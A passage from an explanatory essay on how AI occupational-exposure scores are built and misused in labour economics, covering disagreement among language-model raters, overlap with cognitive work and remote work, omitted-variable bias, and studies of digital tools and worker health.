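Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, tested this with five models from OpenAI, three from Google and one from a third company. Each model rated 44 work activities from a British survey, such as writing long documents, in each of 25 occupation groups, for a total of 1,100 task-occupation cells. The researchers set the threshold at a 25% time saving and let the models spread probabilities over the four labels instead of choosing one. They still gave half weight to tasks that need software or image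 tools. They then scored each worker in the survey based on how important the worker had said each activity was.

The models ranked work by exposure in largely the same order, with rank correlations between pairs of models from 0.74 to 0.92, where 1 would mean identical order. But the scores themselves differed so much that the share of British jobs above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending only on which model did the rating.

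Two models can rank jobs in the same order and still give different shares of highly exposed jobs. Suppose one model gives three jobs scores of 0.20, 0.35 and 0.46, and another gives them 0.30, 0.45 and 0.56. With a cut-off of 0.5, the first model rates none of the jobs as highly exposed and the second rates one in three that way. In the real test, the nine models' average scores ran from 0.29 to 0.46, so for some of them many jobs were probably close to the cut-off.

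Changing the definition of exposure had a similar effect. When Henseke and colleagues raised the required time saving from 25% to 50%, the share of jobs above 0.5 fell from 29% to 4%, but the two rankings of task-occupation cells still had a correlation of 0.90. The percentage of jobs counted as "highly exposed" therefore depends a lot on the model and the definition, while comparisons between more and less exposed occupations depend on them much less.

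This matters for studies of hiring and employment because many need only a ranking of occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, for instance, sorted occupations into fifths by exposure, and Henseke and colleagues list an earlier version of that study among those that used GPT-4's ratings. If GPT-4 rated every occupation's exposure too high by the same amount, the fifths would stay the same.

The rankings still aren't interchangeable. Henseke and colleagues measured how consistently the models ordered the 1,100 cells, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Asking the same model again gave 0.96 for one of Google's models and 0.89 for one of OpenAI's. Rewording the prompt lowered consistency to 0.85. Switching between versions of Google's models lowered it to 0.75, about as much as switching between companies (0.76). A researcher who updates to the newest model from the same company could get a noticeably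 different ranking.

The choice of model affects some results more than others. Henseke and colleagues found that the pay advantage of more exposed occupations in Britain shrank by about 2% of hourly pay after 2022, and all nine models gave nearly the same estimate. (The gap had started to narrow before ChatGPT, so this isn't evidence that AI caused it.) The results for new job adverts were much less stable. With all nine models, adverts initially appeared to fall in the more exposed occupations relative to the others. When the researchers let adverts for jobs that can be done remotely follow their own path over time, seven models gave a significant increase and two gave a small decrease. Remote work and AI exposure overlap so much that there was little variation left to estimate AI's effect from, so small differences between the models changed the result. A study that used only one model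 could have reported a clear increase or no effect.

Averaging the models' ratings reduces some of these errors. Henseke and colleagues estimate that it raises reliability from 0.75 for one model to 0.96 for all nine. But reliability here measures how much the models agree, and averaging can't remove a mistake they all share. The models probably learned from many of the same articles about which jobs AI will change, so if those articles are wrong, the average will be too.

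Rankings also can't show whether the least exposed occupations are unaffected by AI, which matters when those occupations serve as the comparison group. All nine models gave every job some exposure, but the amounts differed from model to model.

### What the scores are meant to measure

Felten and colleagues, who built some of these scores, claim less for them than their use in other studies might suggest. They chose the word "exposure" to avoid implying that AI will replace workers. Telemarketers are the most exposed occupation in their 2023 ranking, but the researchers note that a language model could suggest better replies to telemarketers during a call, or a bot could make the call instead. The score would be the same in both cases, though the effects on jobs could be opposite.

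Eloundou and colleagues likewise don't distinguish between helping workers and replacing them. They describe their score as an estimate of technical capacity and don't predict when anyone will build or adopt the tools, so a high score is not a forecast of AI use or job losses. They also warn that their human raters knew language models well but didn't come from a wide range of occupations, so they may have misjudged unfamiliar work. If jobs can't be split into separate tasks, they add, the analysis "would largely be invalidated".

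Exposure scores are somewhat related to later AI use. In the British survey, the share of workers in the most exposed fifth of jobs who said they used AI software rose from 31% in late 2023 to 47% in the first half of 2024, after adjusting for differences such as age and education. The share in the least exposed fifth stayed below 10%. This supports using exposure to predict who will take up AI, but it doesn't show what happens to their pay or jobs afterwards.

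### Where the four jobs rank

The table shows the language-model scores that Felten and colleagues published in 2023 for the four example jobs, or for the closest occupation on their list. The last column shows the result of applying Eloundou and colleagues' instructions for raters to each job's main tasks. It isn't a published score.

| Job | Felten and colleagues: score (rank) | Likely label under the instructions of Eloundou and colleagues |
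|---|---|---|
| Family therapist | 1.47 (44th) | E0 for sessions, E1 for writing up notes |
| Software developer (applications) | 0.88 (211th) | E1 for writing code |
| Bookkeeping clerk | 0.82 (219th) | E2 where the work needs access to the firm's records |
| Warehouse picker (stock clerks and order fillers) | −0.52 (479th) | E0 |

Software developers and warehouse pickers are the easiest to rank by AI exposure. In Henseke and colleagues' ranking of 78 British occupations, IT and telecommunications professionals come second, and they rank 12th or higher in every model. Elementary storage occupations, the closest match to warehouse pickers, come 76th, and they rank 71st or lower in every model. Webb's score might rank pickers higher, since it tends to be high for physical jobs.

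The bookkeeping clerk's score depends more on the weight given to added software. A chatbot can explain how to record an invoice, but to process a month's invoices it needs access to the accounts. If most of the clerk's tasks are E2, the clerk would score as barely exposed at a weight of 0 and highly exposed at a weight of 1.

Therapists are the hardest to place. Felten and colleagues rank family therapists well above software developers, because the job depends on abilities that people associate with language models, such as understanding and expressing speech. Their method doesn't measure whether clients would accept a chatbot. Eloundou and colleagues told raters to label tasks that require a lot of human interaction as not exposed, and they list counselling among the activities that both people and GPT-4 tended to have difficulty with. The University of Pennsylvania research that Quartz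 summarised placed therapists among the least exposed.

A study that uses the Felten score would count therapists among the workers most affected by AI, while one based on task ratings might put them in the comparison group. If hiring held steady for therapists but fell for developers, the first study would find a smaller effect of AI than the second.

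## How overlapping measures misattribute effects

The scores from Felten and colleagues and from Eloundou and colleagues disagree about family therapists, but they rank occupations similarly across the whole labour market. Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, compared them across 773 occupations and found a correlation of 0.86. Rai thinks this is because both scores largely measure how much cognitive ability a job takes. If so, a study that uses either score will have trouble separating the effects of AI from those of anything else that has affected cognitive jobs.

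### What the scores have in common

The Felten score correlated at 0.85 with Rai's index of cognitive ability, and the Eloundou score at 0.70. Both had even stronger negative correlations with an index of manual ability (−0.91 and −0.83). Neither correlated much with how routine a job is, a main concern of earlier automation research. Rai also found that a single factor accounts for about 88% of the variation in the AI applications behind the Felten score, which helps explain why dropping all of them except language modelling hardly changed the ranking.

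Occupations with high exposure scores pay better. But when Rai compared occupations that take about the same cognitive ability, the more exposed ones paid less. Holding routine work constant made little difference. The higher pay therefore seems to be the usual pay advantage of cognitive work, which the score picks up much as pencil use did in the German surveys. The reversal isn't evidence that AI lowers pay, because pay differed between occupations long before anyone used a language model.

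Webb's patent-based score was nearly unrelated to the other two (0.03 with Felten's and −0.03 with Eloundou's) and only weakly related to cognitive ability (0.13). Its modest link with wages did not reverse. Rai attributes the contrast with the other two scores to their reliance on judgments by people or a language model.

Webb's score isn't necessarily better. Rai calls its validity untested, and a score that avoids cognitive content can still be a poor measure of AI exposure. One check is whether people in high-scoring occupations use AI more. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) calculates the share of workers in each occupation who used generative AI at work, based on four rounds of a survey of American workers between August 2025 and May 2026. The table shows its correlations alongside Rai's.

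| Score | With cognitive ability (Rai) | With the Felten score (Rai) | With workers' use of generative AI (Bick and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felten | 0.85 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Eloundou (GPT-4's ratings) | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Webb | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

The 0.63 figure uses the version of the Eloundou score that gives half weight to tasks needing added software. It would be 0.21 with no weight on those tasks and 0.70 with full weight.

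Webb's score is the weakest of the three guides to AI use, which makes sense if people use language models mostly for cognitive work. Still, its correlation of 0.48 with AI use is high for a score unrelated to Felten's. If all these correlations held in the same data, the two scores would capture different parts of AI use and together account for almost three-quarters of its variation between occupations. This is only a possibility, because the two studies group occupations differently. Webb's score tends to be high for physical jobs, so it is probably more useful for studying AI in factories than for studying chatbots, though factories have their own confounders, such as robots.

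Henseke and colleagues tested how far their exposure index also tracks the use of other technology. In the British survey, workers reported separately whether they used automated machinery, software that simplifies complex mental tasks, information-sharing technology, and software with AI. Within the same broad occupational group, workers at the 75th percentile of exposure were 22.6 percentage points more likely to use AI software than workers at the 25th percentile. But the gap was just as large for information-sharing technology (23.9 points), and it was 17.8 points for software that simplifies mental tasks. There was no clear difference for machinery.

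Also holding constant the worker's use of the other three technologies reduced the gap in AI use from 0.226 to 0.149, so about a third of the link between exposure and AI use overlapped with other digital tools. The estimate was similar for all nine models that rated the tasks, ranging from 0.128 to 0.161. The index therefore contains information specific to AI, even among people in the same broad class of job. But the outcome here is AI use, and a study of pay or hiring has to deal with everything else that affects pay and hiring. In such a study, the overlapping third could matter a great deal.

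### The omitted-variable formula

How much an overlap distorts an estimate depends on two things, and a short formula combines them. Suppose that AI and remote work both changed the junior share of hiring, and that their effects simply add up:

Y = β_A × A + β_R × R + ε

Y is the change in an occupation's junior share, in percentage points. A and R are its exposure to AI and to remote work. Both are standardised, so the average occupation scores 0 and one unit is one standard deviation, which is a typical distance from the average. β_A and β_R are the true effects of one unit of each. ε is everything else, and the formula assumes that it has nothing to do with A or R. A researcher who leaves out remote work gets, apart from chance variation:

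estimate = β_A + β_R × r

Here r is the correlation between A and R or, if the measures aren't standardised, the slope from a regression of R on A. The estimate is AI's true effect plus an extra term, which is the effect of remote work multiplied by r. Collecting more data doesn't shrink this term. It disappears only if remote work has no effect on junior hiring or is uncorrelated with AI exposure.

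Suppose AI's true effect is −0.5 points, remote work's is −1.5 and the correlation between them is 0.7, a little below the 0.77 rank correlation in Lambert and Schindler's data. A study of AI alone finds:

−0.5 + (−1.5 × 0.7) = −1.55

The estimate is three times AI's true effect, and about two-thirds of it comes from remote work. A study of remote work alone is wrong in the same direction, but by less:

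−1.5 + (−0.5 × 0.7) = −1.85

Each study could seem like a complete explanation. Adding the two results would predict a fall of 3.4 points in an occupation one unit above average on both measures, but the true fall is 2 points.

Missing factors can also overlap with AI in time. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates eight months before ChatGPT's release. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, found that the gap between more and less exposed jobs narrowed as rates rose. When they left out interest rates, exposure to language models appeared to have a large effect after ChatGPT's release. Serôdio doubted that higher rates would particularly affect AI-exposed jobs, and this result is evidence that they did. But the rate rise coincided with the end of the pandemic hiring boom, so the apparent effect of interest rates may be due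 to something else.

### Getting the sign wrong

In the remote work example, the estimate was too large but had the right sign. A general measure of digital technology can produce an estimate with the wrong sign, because it combines technologies that may have opposite effects.

Suppose AI lowers the junior share by 1 point per unit and older software, such as accounting programs, raises it by 1 point. A researcher has only a general digital score. It has a correlation of 0.5 with AI and 0.8 with older software, and no effect of its own. The formula now has one term for each technology:

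(−1 × 0.5) + (1 × 0.8) = −0.5 + 0.8 = +0.3

The study finds that digital technology slightly raises junior hiring. That may be a fair description of the digital score, but anyone who uses the score as a stand-in for AI would wrongly conclude that AI raises junior hiring. In this example, AI and older software have equally strong but opposite effects, so whether the study finds a rise or a fall depends only on which of them the score tracks better. Prytkova and colleagues' European estimates likewise showed gains from digital technology as a whole and losses from machine learning.

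Adding a measure of older software helps only partly. If AI and older software have a correlation of 0.4, a regression that includes both the digital score and the software measure gives −0.5 for the digital score. The sign is now right, but the size is half of what it should be because the score is still a weak measure of AI. If the correlation is 0.7, the same regression gives about +0.17. The sign is still wrong because the digital score no longer has a positive relationship with AI once the regression accounts for older software.

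### Should researchers hold computer work constant?

Rai recommends that studies using judgment-based scores control for cognitive content. Defenders of the scores can raise the serious objection that language models work on text held in computers, so exposure to AI ought to overlap with computer work, and controlling for computer work may remove AI's own effect.

This argument starts from a sound premise. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) compared O\*NET's descriptions of occupations with another set of AI exposure scores. The five features most strongly associated with exposure were working with computers, written comprehension, reading comprehension, administrative knowledge, and knowledge of computers and electronics. If a language-model score were unrelated to these features, that would be a reason to distrust it.

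Rai's correlations don't by themselves show that the exposure scores are wrong, since the occupations that need the most cognitive ability may really be the ones where language models can do the most. But even accurate scores can be a bad tool for attributing changes to AI. If high exposure and high cognitive content nearly always go together, a change that affects cognitive jobs for any other reason will look like an effect of AI.

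Overlap alone doesn't mean that the control removes AI's own effect. In the example with remote work, a regression with both measures gives the true effects, −0.5 for AI and −1.5 for remote work, and would do so even if the correlation were 0.9. Overlap does make the estimates less precise, because the regression can use only the part of the AI score that the other measure doesn't predict. With a correlation of 0.85, that is 28% of the variation in the Felten score (1 − 0.85²). With a correlation of 0.70, it is 51% for the Eloundou score. Other things being equal, the margin of error is about 1.9 times larger for the Felten score and 1.4 times larger for the Eloundou score than it would be without overlap.

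Henseke and colleagues encountered the problem of overlapping measures when they studied British job adverts. Their AI exposure index had a correlation of 0.82 with how far people in an occupation work from home. When they controlled for remote work, the estimated effect of exposure on adverts, averaged over nine models, moved from −0.137 to +0.094, and its standard error rose from 0.033 to 0.069. The new estimate is compatible with no effect, a moderate increase or a small fall, so it doesn't prove that AI had no effect on adverts.

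Controlling for a variable can also increase bias if the variable affects hiring only through AI exposure. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) calls this bias amplification. Suppose cognitive content mattered for hiring only because language models are good at cognitive tasks, and some unrelated factor also distorted the estimate. Holding cognitive content constant would then remove useful variation in AI exposure but none of the distortion. If cognitive content and AI exposure had a correlation of 0.85, the bias would become 3.6 times larger (1 / 0.28). This is an argument against controlling for everything correlated with AI exposure. But cognitive content probably does affect hiring in other ways, since remote work and the technology layoffs were concentrated in cognitive jobs. Rai's recommendation is therefore reasonable for studies of the years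 since 2020.

Overlap alone therefore does not justify the objection. The objection holds if computer work is partly a result of AI, or if the AI score is a noisier measure than the control.

### Confounders and channels

Whether to control for a variable depends on what causes what. Cinelli and colleagues distinguish the main cases with diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. A confounder has arrows to both the factor under study and the outcome, and a researcher should hold it constant. A channel, which they call a mediator, lies on the path from that factor to the outcome.

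Suppose AI takes over the drafting of routine documents, so firms need fewer juniors to draft them. AI then affects junior hiring by reducing the amount of drafting left for people. A researcher who holds that amount constant may find no effect of AI on junior hiring, because comparing occupations with equal amounts of drafting left excludes the step through which AI reduced it. Cinelli and colleagues call this overcontrol bias. The comparison estimates a direct effect, which may be useful to someone who wants to know only whether AI affects hiring in ways other than drafting, but the total effect matters to a graduate looking for a job.

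The date of a measure helps tell the cases apart. An occupation's computer use in 2019 can't be a result of ChatGPT, but its computer use in 2024 might be. The British survey measured AI and the other technologies at the same time, in 2023–24. If some workers got AI as a feature of their information-sharing software, holding that software constant would remove some genuine AI use, and 0.149 would be too low. If employers who like new technology buy both, 0.226 would be too high, and both of these could be true at once.

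Controlling for a consequence of the cause being studied can even reverse a result. Cinelli and colleagues use the example of babies born to smokers, who are more likely to die than other babies. Among babies with low birth weight, however, those born to smokers were less likely to die, so controlling for birth weight made smoking look protective. Smoking is one cause of low birth weight, so a small baby whose mother didn't smoke must be small for some other reason, such as malnutrition or a birth defect, and some of those reasons are more dangerous.

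Remote work and AI are a harder case because one may have caused the other. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (Schubert, 2026) tested whether remote work during the pandemic led firms to take up generative AI later. Because firms choose how much remote work to offer, Schubert used the pressure they faced from other employers offering it in the same labour markets. A 10-point increase in the share of remote jobs in 2021–22 raised the share of adverts mentioning generative AI in 2023–24 by 0.4 percentage points in comparisons across firms, and by 0.7 points in comparisons between occupations within the same firm.

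Schubert argues that remote work led firms to invest in data systems, cloud access and technical staff, which then made AI easier to introduce. The effect was larger in firms that later ordered staff back to the office, perhaps because those firms found remote work unproductive and turned to automation. Job adverts don't capture employees who use a chatbot without being asked to, so the estimates cover only official adoption.

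If remote work leads to AI adoption, it confounds estimates of AI's effect on hiring, because it affects both. AI is then a channel through which remote work affects hiring, so a regression that includes both measures gives AI's total effect but only the direct effect of remote work. In the earlier example, the study of remote work alone found −1.85, against a true effect of −1.5. The same data are consistent with two explanations of the extra −0.35. It is an error if remote work and AI merely happen in the same occupations. But if the whole correlation of 0.7 arose because remote work brought AI in, it is the part of remote work's effect that works through AI, and −1.85 is the correct total effect.

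Forked Lightning makes a similar objection to treating remote work and AI as rival explanations. The newsletter argues that they "have worked in sequence", because remote work moved office routines into shared documents, message threads and customer tickets that software can read. On that view, there is no single way to divide the fall in junior hiring between them, because part of it needed both. Schubert's results support the idea that remote work led to AI use, but they don't show how much AI then reduced junior hiring.

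Remote work can't have changed an occupation's AI exposure score, because raters assign the score from task descriptions. It can only have changed how many firms use AI for those tasks. If it led more firms to do so, AI's effect should be larger where remote work is more common, and a formula that adds the effects of AI and remote work will miss this.

Controlling for something that came before AI can also bias the estimate. Cinelli and colleagues describe a case in which the estimate is biased with or without the control. Suppose firms that like new technology offer more remote work and later adopt more AI. Suppose also that firms in expensive cities offer more remote work, and that they hire fewer juniors because few can afford to live there. If remote work itself makes firms less willing to hire juniors, a researcher who leaves it out will attribute some of its effect to AI. But if the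 researcher compares only firms with the same amount of remote work, those less interested in technology are more likely to be in expensive cities. The comparison then mixes the effect of AI with that of housing costs, and nobody can tell which bias is larger without further assumptions.

### When one measure is noisier than the other

A regression that includes measures of both remote work and AI separates their effects correctly only if each measure captures what it is supposed to. The AI measures seem worse at this, because Lambert and Schindler's main remote-work measure reflects what employers actually offered, while their main AI measure reflects only GPT-4's judgments.

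In the example above, such a regression gave −0.5 for AI and −1.5 for remote work. It would give about the same estimates if AI lowered the junior share by about 2 points and remote work had no effect at all. Suppose the correlation with true AI exposure is 0.77 for the AI score and 0.91 for remote work. The two measures would then still have a correlation of 0.7 with each other, and the regression would wrongly attribute most of AI's effect to remote work, because remote work tracks true AI exposure more closely than the AI score does.

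That is an extreme case, and remote work seems unlikely to be a better measure of AI exposure than the scores designed for it. But any random error in the AI score means that some of AI's effect is attributed to remote work. How much depends on the size of the error and on how closely remote work tracks true exposure.

Lambert and Schindler simulated data in which AI had all of the effect and remote work none, then added random noise to the AI measure. When the noise was as large as the signal, they report misattribution rates of 4.8% for new hires and 2.2% for job adverts. They conclude that the AI measure would have to be implausibly bad for a true AI effect to show up as an effect of remote work. This makes random noise a poor explanation for their results as a whole, though this conclusion depends on how closely remote work is correlated with true AI exposure, which nobody can observe.

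Errors that aren't random are harder to deal with. Lambert and Schindler also used the average of two AI indices to correct a third for noise, which works when the indices' errors are independent. The method implies a reliability for each index, which should lie between 0 and 1, but only the Eloundou index produced values in that range. Lambert and Schindler take this as further evidence that random noise doesn't explain their results. It could also mean that the indices measure partly different things or share mistakes, in which case comparing them can't show how far off they are.

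*Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026) also combined several exposure scores, treating each as a noisy measure of one hidden quantity. Across 333 occupations, the corrected score had a rank correlation of only 0.28 with the share of workers who reported using AI in 2024. This may be partly because workers had had little time to adopt the tools. But if the existing scores mostly have in common that they measure how cognitive the work is, removing the noise may produce a cleaner measure of cognitive content rather than of AI exposure.

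### When two estimates make a range

Researchers who aren't sure whether a variable is a confounder or a channel often report their estimate with and without it. The true effect may not be between the two estimates. In the remote-work example, AI's effect could be outside the range from −1.55 to −0.5.

Estimates with and without a control for software use bracket AI's true effect under particular conditions. Suppose AI's total effect on the junior share is −1 point, of which −0.5 works through office software. Suppose also that firms with a lot of software were already cutting juniors for other reasons, which adds −0.55 to the estimate without the control. That estimate is −1.55 because it includes the unrelated cuts. The estimate with the control is −0.5 because it leaves out the part of AI's effect that works through software. The true effect lies between them because the unrelated cuts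 and AI's effect through software both lower the junior share, so the first estimate is too negative and the second is not negative enough.

Suppose instead that AI leads firms to buy software that makes juniors more useful, which raises the junior share by 0.4 points. For the total effect to be −1, AI's other effects must add up to −1.4. The estimate is still −1.55 without the control, but −1.4 with it. Both estimates overstate the true decline of 1 point, even though they are close enough to each other to seem reliable.

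An unmeasured confounder can cause the same failure. If higher interest rates had added −0.7 to both original estimates, the range would have run from −2.25 to −1.2, which doesn't include −1 either. An inaccurate measure of software is also a problem, because controlling for it removes only some of the unrelated cuts. In the case of the expensive cities, adding the control introduces a new bias. A researcher who presents the two estimates as a range therefore has to assume that the control is accurate and creates no bias of its own, that the confounding and the channel push the estimate in the same direction, and that no other confounder matters. Hiring data can't confirm all of these assumptions.

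It must also be clear that the two estimates measure an effect of AI. Yu (2026), in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, compared AI exposure with working conditions in 754 American occupations, using O\*NET ratings of hazards, dirt, repetition and lack of discretion. More exposed occupations had better conditions. After Yu adjusted for physical demands, wages and required education, training and experience, the link with a language-model score was no longer clearly different from zero, but the link with the Felten score remained. The estimates before and after the adjustment describe which jobs are exposed to AI, not how much AI improves them. Office work was cleaner and safer than construction long before language models existed. AI's effect on conditions in the exposed jobs could therefore lie inside or outside the range between the two estimates.

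## Job quality and health in studies of digital tools

Technology can change how fast people work, how closely managers watch them and how healthy they are, even if it doesn't change how many people have jobs. Most large studies of these outcomes measure digital tools in general, but researchers also cite them as evidence about AI.

Algorithmic management means using software to do part or all of a manager's job, such as assigning tasks, evaluating performance or deciding rewards. In their review of AI and jobs, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that its adoption has reached 90% in the US and 79% across European countries. They give these figures while introducing research on generative AI as a manager. *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work* (2025) identifies the source as an OECD survey of employers. But that survey counts any software that automates managerial tasks,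 so a shift planner that follows fixed rules would count as well as a system that learns from data.

### Computerised systems and working conditions

*Job quality and digitalisation* (Piasna, 2024), a study for the European Trade Union Institute, used a 2021 telephone survey of workers in all 27 EU countries. Interviewers asked 29,035 people how far a computerised system influenced what they did at work, without giving examples. Piasna notes that the answers may cover tracking devices, AI that assigns tasks, productivity tools or machinery that sets the speed of an assembly line.

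Piasna compared workers with the same gender, age, employment status, detailed occupation and country. Those who reported a strong influence of digital tools on their work more often worked at high speed, to tight deadlines, and had to come in at short notice. Those who reported any influence were more likely to work in their free time and had a worse work–life balance. They also had more predictable incomes and better career prospects, but were more likely to think they might lose their job within six months. Workers who reported a strong influence faced relatively few physical risks, such as heavy loads and noise, but were the most exposed to repetitive hand movements.

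Some of these results depend on which workers Piasna compared. In the workforce as a whole, people in more digital jobs had to work at short notice less often, but among people in similar jobs, those in the more digital ones had to do so more often. People whose work was strongly influenced by computers also had slightly more autonomy, but this difference disappeared when Piasna accounted for the kinds of jobs they did. The exceptions were the self-employed, among whom computer influence was associated with less autonomy for freelancers and more for others.

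The survey took place at a single point in time, so it can't establish that the software caused the difference. A firm that is losing money might buy scheduling software and also push its staff harder, a possibility Piasna did not test. If the software itself extended the working day, people whose work was strongly influenced by computers should also have worked more in their free time than those whose work was slightly influenced, but both groups did about the same amount of free-time work. Piasna calls this puzzling and suggests that the survey may have missed other relevant factors. The evidence that work is more intense where computer systems direct it is fairly strong, but it doesn't show how much of this involves AI.

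Another approach is to ask workers directly what technology does to their jobs. *Digitalisation and workers wellbeing* (González Vázquez, Curtarelli and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of a 2022 survey of 25,683 workers in the EU. The paper, published jointly by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety and health at work, summarises research by both and makes no new estimates. The table compares platform workers, who get their jobs through apps or websites, with everyone else.

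| What digital technology does, according to workers | Platform workers | Other workers |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the speed or pace of their work | 60% | 52% |
| Makes them work alone | 54% | 43% |
| Increases surveillance | 41% | 37% |
| Increases their workload | 40% | 32% |
| Reduces their autonomy | 24% | 19% |

These answers cover every kind of digital technology. Someone might say that technology sets their pace because their inbox is overflowing or because an algorithm times each task. Workers may also misjudge the cause. A person who has to work faster because colleagues have left might blame the software that passes on the extra tasks.

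The same paper links AI-based management with stress, faster work and loss of autonomy, but describes the evidence that it has worsened job quality in Europe as inconclusive. Case studies of logistics and health care in Italy and France found no major deterioration, while those in India and South Africa were much more negative. Other case studies found that automation often reduced physical effort, and in some cases also made work more intense or gave workers less say over it. The effects of digital technology differ by tool and workplace, and a single percentage for all of it doesn't describe AI in particular.

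### Smart tools and ordinary computers

A German study, *Are We Yet Sick of New Technologies?* (Arntz, Findeisen and colleagues, 2024), came closer to separating newer technology from older. It combined social security records with a 2019 survey of 3,235 people who had worked in the surveyed firms in 2011. The survey asked about their tools in both years and distinguished computer-assisted tools, such as laptops and digital measuring devices, from "smart" tools, which automatically send or receive information to control or optimise work across different parts of a company.

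Workers rated how smart their office technology and their machines were, each from 0 to 4. Arntz and colleagues then calculated how much each worker's tools had changed:

ΔDigi = w × ΔICT + (1 − w) × ΔMachines

ΔICT is the change in the rating for office technology, ΔMachines is the change for machines, and w is the share of office technology in the worker's tool use in 2011. For someone who used machines three times as often as office technology, w is 0.25. If the rating for machines rose from 1 to 3 and the rating for office technology stayed the same, the score is 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. The average increase was 0.48. The researchers made a similar score for ordinary computer-assisted tools.

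The third of workers whose 2011 jobs had the least in common with office work were classed as manual and the rest as cognitive. The estimates in the table use the fullest set of controls, which included personality, earlier health, occupation, industry and type of firm. Each row shows the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase, which is 1.13 points for smart tools.

| Change in tools | Self-rated health (10-point scale) | Sick days in a year |
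|---|---|---|
| Smarter tools, manual workers | −0.22 | +7.6 |
| Smarter tools, cognitive workers | +0.07 | −1.2 |
| More computer-assisted tools, all workers | −0.08 | +0.3 |

Only the estimates for manual workers are distinguishable from zero, and the one for self-rated health is borderline. Manual workers' tools became smarter by about a third of a standard deviation on average, so the typical effect was roughly 2.7 more sick days in 2019, when manual workers took an average of 13.5.

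The researchers suspected that the extra sick days came from the stress of adapting to more complex work. Workers whose tools became smarter reported more deadline and performance pressure, more contact with customers and more demanding mathematics. Using ordinary computers more didn't clearly increase pressure. Smarter tools had no clear effect on earnings, employment or fear of losing a job, which makes those unlikely explanations for the sick days. Among manual workers who had no training in the previous year, a one-standard-deviation increase in smarter tools was associated with 11.5 more sick days, compared with less than one more day among those who had training. People in poor health may be less likely to take part in training, which could explain some of this gap, but firms that expanded their computer training also saw a smaller decline in self-rated health.

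This design relates changes in each worker's health to changes in the same worker's tools, which is better than comparing different people in a single year. But the survey asked people in 2019 to remember 2011. Interviewers prompted their memories with the Fukushima nuclear accident, a football World Cup or a personal event. Someone who felt ill in 2019 might still remember 2011 as a time when their health was better and their work easier, which would make smart tools look more harmful. The sick-day figures exist only for 2019, so permanent differences between workers don't cancel out as they do for self-rated health.

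The results also can't be used to estimate an effect of AI. People whose tools became smarter used more AI, but also more big data, blockchain, virtual reality and connected devices. Arntz and colleagues estimated one effect for all of them, so the harm could have come from a networked machine with no AI in it. Their data end three years before ChatGPT was released. The results do show that the kind of digital technology matters, since a measure that combined smart tools with ordinary computers would have understated the harm to manual workers.

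### Studies that measure AI

Giuntella, Konig and Stella (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers*, also studied Germany but ranked workers by their occupation's exposure to AI. They used surveys that followed people from 2000 to 2020 and a difference-in-differences design. Wellbeing and health followed similar paths in the more and less exposed groups before AI became widely available. They found no sizeable harm to wellbeing or mental health after that point. If anything, health improved, and they think this may be because the exposed workers' jobs became less physically demanding.

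This seems to conflict with the harm that Arntz and colleagues found in the same country over some of the same years, but the two studies compare different groups. Most AI exposure scores are low for manual work. If this study's score was too, many of the manual workers whose health suffered from smart tools would have been in the comparison group, which would make AI-exposed workers look healthier by contrast.

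Estimates from Arntz and colleagues suggest how large this error could be. Smarter tools lowered the average manual worker's self-rated health by about 0.08 points (0.22 × 0.35). Suppose that AI had no effect on anybody, all the AI-exposed workers were cognitive, and everyone in the comparison group was manual. A difference-in-differences estimate would still show a health gain of 0.08 points for the exposed group, about as much as people lose in two years of ageing. The real groups would be more mixed, so the error would be smaller.

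Physical work is an even greater problem for a study that compares occupations at one point in time. In Yu's American data, an occupation one standard deviation higher on the language-model score was 0.34 standard deviations lower on the index of dull, dirty and dangerous conditions, but only 0.09 lower after adjustment for physical demands such as climbing and kneeling.

In Yu's index, "dull" covered both a lack of freedom to set tasks and priorities, and work that was repetitive or paced by machines. Workers in exposed occupations clearly had more of that freedom (a difference of 0.33 standard deviations), but the difference in repetition and machine-set pace was only 0.10 and could be zero. Citing the combined result as evidence that AI-exposed jobs are less repetitive would overstate it. According to Yu, a European comparison by Parteka and colleagues similarly found better conditions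 in occupations exposed to AI than in those exposed to other technologies such as robots. This describes the jobs where AI exposure is high, but does not show that AI improved them.

Asking workers about AI avoids the need for an occupational score, but the answers depend on what the question includes. Two surveys point in opposite directions:

- In *Associations of artificial intelligence use at work with psychological distress*, researchers counted how many kinds of task employed Americans did with AI in 2026. Nearly half did none. People who used AI for more tasks were slightly more satisfied with their lives, by 0.10 standard deviations for each standard deviation of use. The figure was 0.11 when the researchers also accounted for occupation and remote work, among other things.
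- *Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit* covers more than 8,000 employees in the EU. Its measure of "AI exposure" combines AI systems with algorithmic task allocation and automated tracking. More exposed employees reported slightly lower life satisfaction and financial security.

The difference may reflect who controls the technology. People who use a chatbot to draft a report have probably chosen to, while few people choose to have software track them. The surveys also cover different countries and use different controls, so the difference in what they measure may not explain the whole gap. Neither result shows causation, since people who are doing well at work may be more willing to try new tools. The European measure is also limited as evidence about AI, because software can track workers and allocate tasks without using AI.

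Trials of a particular AI tool avoid most of these difficulties. *Artificial intelligence-driven work systems and employee burnout*, a systematic review, lists several studies of "ambient scribes", which listen to a medical consultation and draft the notes. One trial gave the tool to 66 practitioners in stages, in random order, so those still waiting served as a comparison. Scores for exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 points (confidence interval 0.25 to 0.62). In another study of 263 clinicians, the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after the tool was introduced, but there was no comparison group, so other changes during the same period could have contributed.

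The randomised trial is the best evidence here that AI itself affected wellbeing, but it tested a tool that relieves clinicians of paperwork, which many of them presumably dislike. It doesn't show that workers would feel better if AI set their targets.

### Why the warehouse picker is a hard case

*Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), a study of Amazon warehouses, describes warehouses and call centres as perhaps the workplaces where algorithmic monitoring and performance management are most dominant. It also cites research finding that some forms of algorithmic management were more lenient and that tracking made women who work through apps feel safer.

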